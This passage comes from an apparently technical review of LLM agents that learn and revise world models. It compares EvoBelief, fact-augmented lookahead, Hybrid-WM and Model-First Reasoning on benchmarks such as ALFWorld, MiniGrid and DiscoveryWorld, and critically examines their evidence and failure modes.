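| ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5, none | 33.6 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5, past observations | 45.5 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4, none | 46.3 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 76.1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4, past observations | 50.0 | 55.2 | 72.4 | 76.9 |
| ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5, none | 55.6 | 46.7 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
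| ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5, past observations | 50.0 | 47.8 | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4, none | 41.1 | 53.3 | 65.6 | 71.1 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4, past observations | 46.7 | 58.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 |

EvoBelief's lead over Frozen WM is statistically significant in all eight rows, but its lead over WorldEvolver is significant in only three, all in ALFWorld. Part of the benefit seems to come from having any memory at all. In ALFWorld, past observations cut EvoBelief's lead over Frozen WM from 24 points to 11 with Haiku and from 31 to 22 with GPT-5.4.

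Most of the rules were mundane. With GPT-5.4 and no memory, adopted rules changed 304 decisions in ALFWorld, and 254 of those came from two rules about what happens when the agent goes somewhere. The cooling rule accounted for three. Some of the other moves, such as walking to the fridge, may have helped meet the cooling rule's condition, but much of the gain could also come from the program making the agent search more places.

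In the 90 ScienceWorld tasks run with GPT-5.4 and no memory, the agent spent 424 steps on experiments, but adopted rules guided only 14 decisions. The improvement there probably came more from the experiments than from the stored rules.

EvoBelief makes two model calls per decision in ALFWorld and about six in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld it still used fewer calls per task than Frozen WM, because it needed fewer decisions.

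### Misleading keys and a silent change

In the third environment, MiniGrid, the prior is wrong by design. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent is not told about the change. Two of the three versions add another unexpected rule. In one, the agent can lift the box only after shutting the door again and emptying its hands. In the other, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must then open it with empty hands.

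The table gives the percentage of episodes that agents using Haiku 4.5 solved before and after the change of key.

| Version | Frozen WM | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading key only | 48.3 → 50.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 83.3 → 78.3 |
| Door must be shut again | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 61.7 → 95.0 |
| Door opens in two steps | 1.7 → 0 | 6.7 → 16.7 | 78.3 → 81.7 |

The researchers had used the layouts for the two harder versions while building the system. On new layouts, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of episodes and Frozen WM solved 1.3%. When the researchers also swapped the names of all colours and rooms, EvoBelief solved 80.8% and Frozen WM solved 7.1%, so EvoBelief's rules did not depend on familiar names.

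In one run, an experiment in episode 5 supported the rule that the blue key opens the door. The program dropped this rule within three decisions because the rule didn't account for whether the door was locked, and it adopted a better one in episode 6. The new rule worked until episode 20 but failed in episodes 21 and 22, so the program discarded the old evidence. By episode 26, it had adopted a rule for the green key.

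Frozen WM's near-zero scores make the model look less able to revise its assumptions than it is. In MiniGrid, Frozen WM carries nothing from one episode to the next, so it starts each one without knowing which key worked before. Models can revise an assumption within an episode. In a first episode of the shut-door version, ReAct tried the red key, went through the others and opened the door with the blue one on its fourteenth step. It then failed three times to lift the box because it never closed the door, so it had not seen that the box can be lifted when the door is shut.

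Wang and colleagues also tested EvoBelief with parts removed. With either the learned rules or the experiments removed, it solved only 0.4% of episodes. A third variant learned rules and ran experiments but never carried out a plan based on the rules. It solved 57.1%, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts. Much of the gain comes from making the agent try things, since experiments often brought it most of the way to the goal. Adopting a rule after one supporting case instead of two made almost no difference (68.3%). In MiniGrid the same action always has the same effect, so one case is usually enough. Two cases would be far too few to establish a rule about a courier that is late 30% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that random effects call for statistical tests.

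EvoBelief averaged 98 model calls per MiniGrid episode and Frozen WM 178, again because EvoBelief finished sooner.

### Laws that the prior cannot supply

DiscoveryWorld, a simulated science environment, hides laws that no amount of general knowledge would reveal. In its Reactor Lab, a reactor starts only when the agent tunes it to within 2 Hz of a frequency that depends on some property of a crystal. In one run, the program fitted the law

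frequency = 105.00 × temperature + 95.96

and, before testing it, predicted 1,966 Hz for a crystal at 17.81 degrees. The reactor started at that setting. Along the way, experiments had contradicted 18 rival laws.

With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 hard ones, while ReAct, WorldEvolver and the benchmark's own agent completed none. This is strong evidence that the procedure as a whole works, but code did the curve fitting, so the result is only partly due to the language model. In a second set of tasks, about which nutrients make a seed grow, EvoBelief completed 9 of 12 normal tasks and 10 of 12 hard ones. The best competing agent completed 6 normal and 9 hard tasks, and those differences could be due to chance.

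### Facts from past episodes and lookahead

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies more on the language model. After each episode, the model reads what happened and writes short facts that would have helped, such as the position of a hole. The system then replays the episode, asks the model to predict each next step with and without the new fact, and keeps the fact if the predictions improve. It drops a fact if observations in the next episode contradict it.

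To choose an action, the model proposes a few options, imagines the result of each, and continues from there for a limited number of steps. The system gives action a the value

Q(o, a) = r′ − λ + γ V(o′)

Here o is the current observation, o′ the imagined next one, r′ the imagined reward, λ a small penalty per step, V the model's estimate of how good the imagined situation is, and γ a discount on later rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

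The table gives total rewards over 300 steps. In the frozen lake, the agent crosses a 4-by-4 board where most squares can be holes. CrafterMini is a small game about gathering materials and making tools.

| Method | Frozen lake | CrafterMini | ALFWorld A | ALFWorld B | ALFWorld C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
| Facts only | 20.2 | 149.7 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
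| Neither (ReAct) | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Lookahead only (Tree of Thoughts) | −56.2 | 51.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Random actions | −80.0 | −289.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the frozen lake, ReAct did much worse than random play, perhaps because it kept walking into the same holes. An agent could not work out where the holes were from its priors, so the recorded facts helped there by keeping evidence from one episode to the next.

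Holt and colleagues conclude that the facts contribute most of the gain. The results on the frozen lake and CrafterMini are consistent with this, but in two of the three ALFWorld tasks, the agent with facts alone did worse than the agent with neither facts nor lookahead. The margins of error are also wide (±20 for the top score on the frozen lake), and the paper gives the number of repeat runs as ten in one place and three in another.

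Lookahead can take a lot of computation. With the paper's example settings of four options per situation and three steps of depth, a full search simulates 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 transitions for a single action. The system reduces this computation by reusing answers to repeated questions.

### A trained network as a second opinion

Both of the designs so far test predictions against recorded events. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, instead check the model's claims before it acts, using a small neural network that they trained on true examples of what each action does. Their system, Hybrid-WM, works as follows:

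1. The network predicts the effect, risk and value of the available actions, and the system puts the most valuable and the riskiest ones in the prompt.
2. The language model chooses an action and writes down the state it expects afterwards.
3. The system compares the two predictions. If they disagree strongly, it asks the model to revise, and if the action looks risky, it suggests safer ones.
4. The agent acts and reads the true new state.

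The comparison uses

agreement = |M ∩ N| / |M ∪ N|

where M is the set of items that the model expects to change and N the set that the network expects to change. In the paper's example, the model claims that one action will complete tasks 3 and 7, but the network expects only task 3 to change. The agreement is 1/2, and the system points out that task 7 still depends on an unfinished task. The formula ignores what an item changes into, so the two could agree perfectly even if one expected success and the other failure.

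Song and Cai worry that a false claim will affect an agent's later plans. An agent that wrongly believes it has opened a door will plan to walk through it, and may base further plans on that one. They measure what share of the model's claims about the next state are false.

| Test | Success, agent alone | Success, Hybrid-WM | False claims, agent alone | False claims, Hybrid-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
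| Simulated agent, four kinds of task | 66.8% | 83.8% | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, same four kinds | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, searching a network of facts | 83.3% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

The headline success rates come from a program that imitates a language model and was calibrated on five runs of GPT-4o-mini. In real runs on the same kinds of task, the agent succeeded every time with or without the network. The system removed most of the false claims and used about 20% more tokens, but those claims had not been causing failures. The agent reads the true state after every action, which probably corrects a false claim before it can cause a failure. In the search task, Hybrid-WM used about 75% more tokens and gained 4 points.

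The evidence that errors spread also comes from simulation. Over ten steps, the imitated agent's error rate rose from 24.0% to 39.3%, while Hybrid-WM's rose from 11.9% to 16.4%. A real test would insert a false claim into an agent's context and count the later errors that depend on it.

The paper proves that if the check catches a share α of false predictions, and revision fixes a share β of those, the error rate is multiplied by 1 − αβ. The proof assumes that revision never spoils a correct prediction. This assumption would fail wherever the network is wrong and the model follows it. The network also needs training data with true outcomes, which a shop doesn't have for its couriers.

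### Writing the model before the plan

*Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (Kumar and Rana, 2025) uses only two prompts. In the first, the language model lists the objects, the properties that can change, the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints, but it may not propose a solution. In the second, it writes a plan "using only the model defined above".

They tried this on tasks such as medication schedules and route planning, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They rated constraint violations in selected examples as "low" with this method, "medium-low" with ReAct and "medium" with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers knew which method they were testing, and such ratings can't show how often plans worked or how much computation the extra text required. A more careful test in the car wash study found that asking models to list preconditions did not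 significantly improve their ability to tell a real constraint from an absent one.

The method never tests the written model against the environment, so the result depends heavily on the agent's answer to the first prompt. If the parcel agent leaves the Thursday note out of its list, the second prompt in effect instructs it to ignore the note, even though the note is still in the context.

### When the record is wrong

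When the same language model proposes a rule, judges the evidence and writes the record, its pre-training priors can influence all three steps. The designs differ in how far they prevent this.

| Design | What proposes the belief | What tests it | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoBelief | Mostly code, from recorded outcomes | Later outcomes, scored by code | Counterexamples |
| Fact-augmented lookahead | The language model | The model's predictions for the same episode | A contradiction in the next episode |
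| Hybrid-WM | The language model | A separately trained network | Revision, or the next observation |
| Model-First Reasoning | The language model | Nothing outside the model | Nothing, unless someone edits the list |

Frozen WM illustrates why having a model check its own choices gives little protection against errors. In the harder MiniGrid versions, the model that chose the red key also predicted that this key would work, so the prediction gave it no reason to choose differently.

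Replaying an episode is a stricter check, but a wrong fact can still pass it. Suppose an agent tries to cool a mug from across the kitchen, reads "Nothing happens", and records "The fridge does not work". With this fact, the model correctly predicts in the replay that nothing will happen, so the system keeps it. The agent then has no reason to use the fridge again, so it never makes the observation that would contradict the fact.

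Stored experience can also make predictions worse. Wang and colleagues tested how well a model predicted state changes after 1,500 held-out actions in each environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.76 in ALFWorld and 0.73 in ScienceWorld with no stored knowledge. With WorldEvolver's full memory it scored 0.73 and 0.67, and with EvoBelief's rules it scored 0.85 and 0.75. However, WorldEvolver's memory improved predictions of whether an action was possible in ScienceWorld. The lower state-change scores with this memory could come from irrelevant records as well as wrong ones.

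Guidance from other sources carries a similar risk. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu et al., 2026) tested agents in navigation, cooking, games and web tasks with guidance that varied in accuracy and relevance, and reports critical failures. An agent may question its own notes even less. In the document tests, models held on to an answer more firmly once it appeared in the conversation as their own, and the Pokémon agent spent hours looking for an item that existed only in its prior and its notes.

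Having code judge the evidence removes the model's prior from that step but leaves room for the programmer's mistakes. In an early version of the plant task, EvoBelief found the correct nutrient rule, but the program retired it when nothing grew in soil that had no seed in it. The researchers changed the program so that an absent plant counts as a counterexample only after the agent has planted a seed and waited, and they tested the new version on fresh tasks. Someone also has to decide in advance, for each environment, which conditions and outcomes the program can record.

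In all of EvoBelief's tests of a changing environment, an adopted rule fails visibly, as when the blue key stops working. A change is harder to notice when an action that a rule excludes becomes possible. If the shop's agent has adopted the rule that the courier doesn't collect on Thursdays, it will keep taking Thursday parcels to the depot after collections resume and see nothing wrong. EvoBelief allows an experiment only when no adopted rule answers the question, so the agent would have no reason to book a collection and discover the change.
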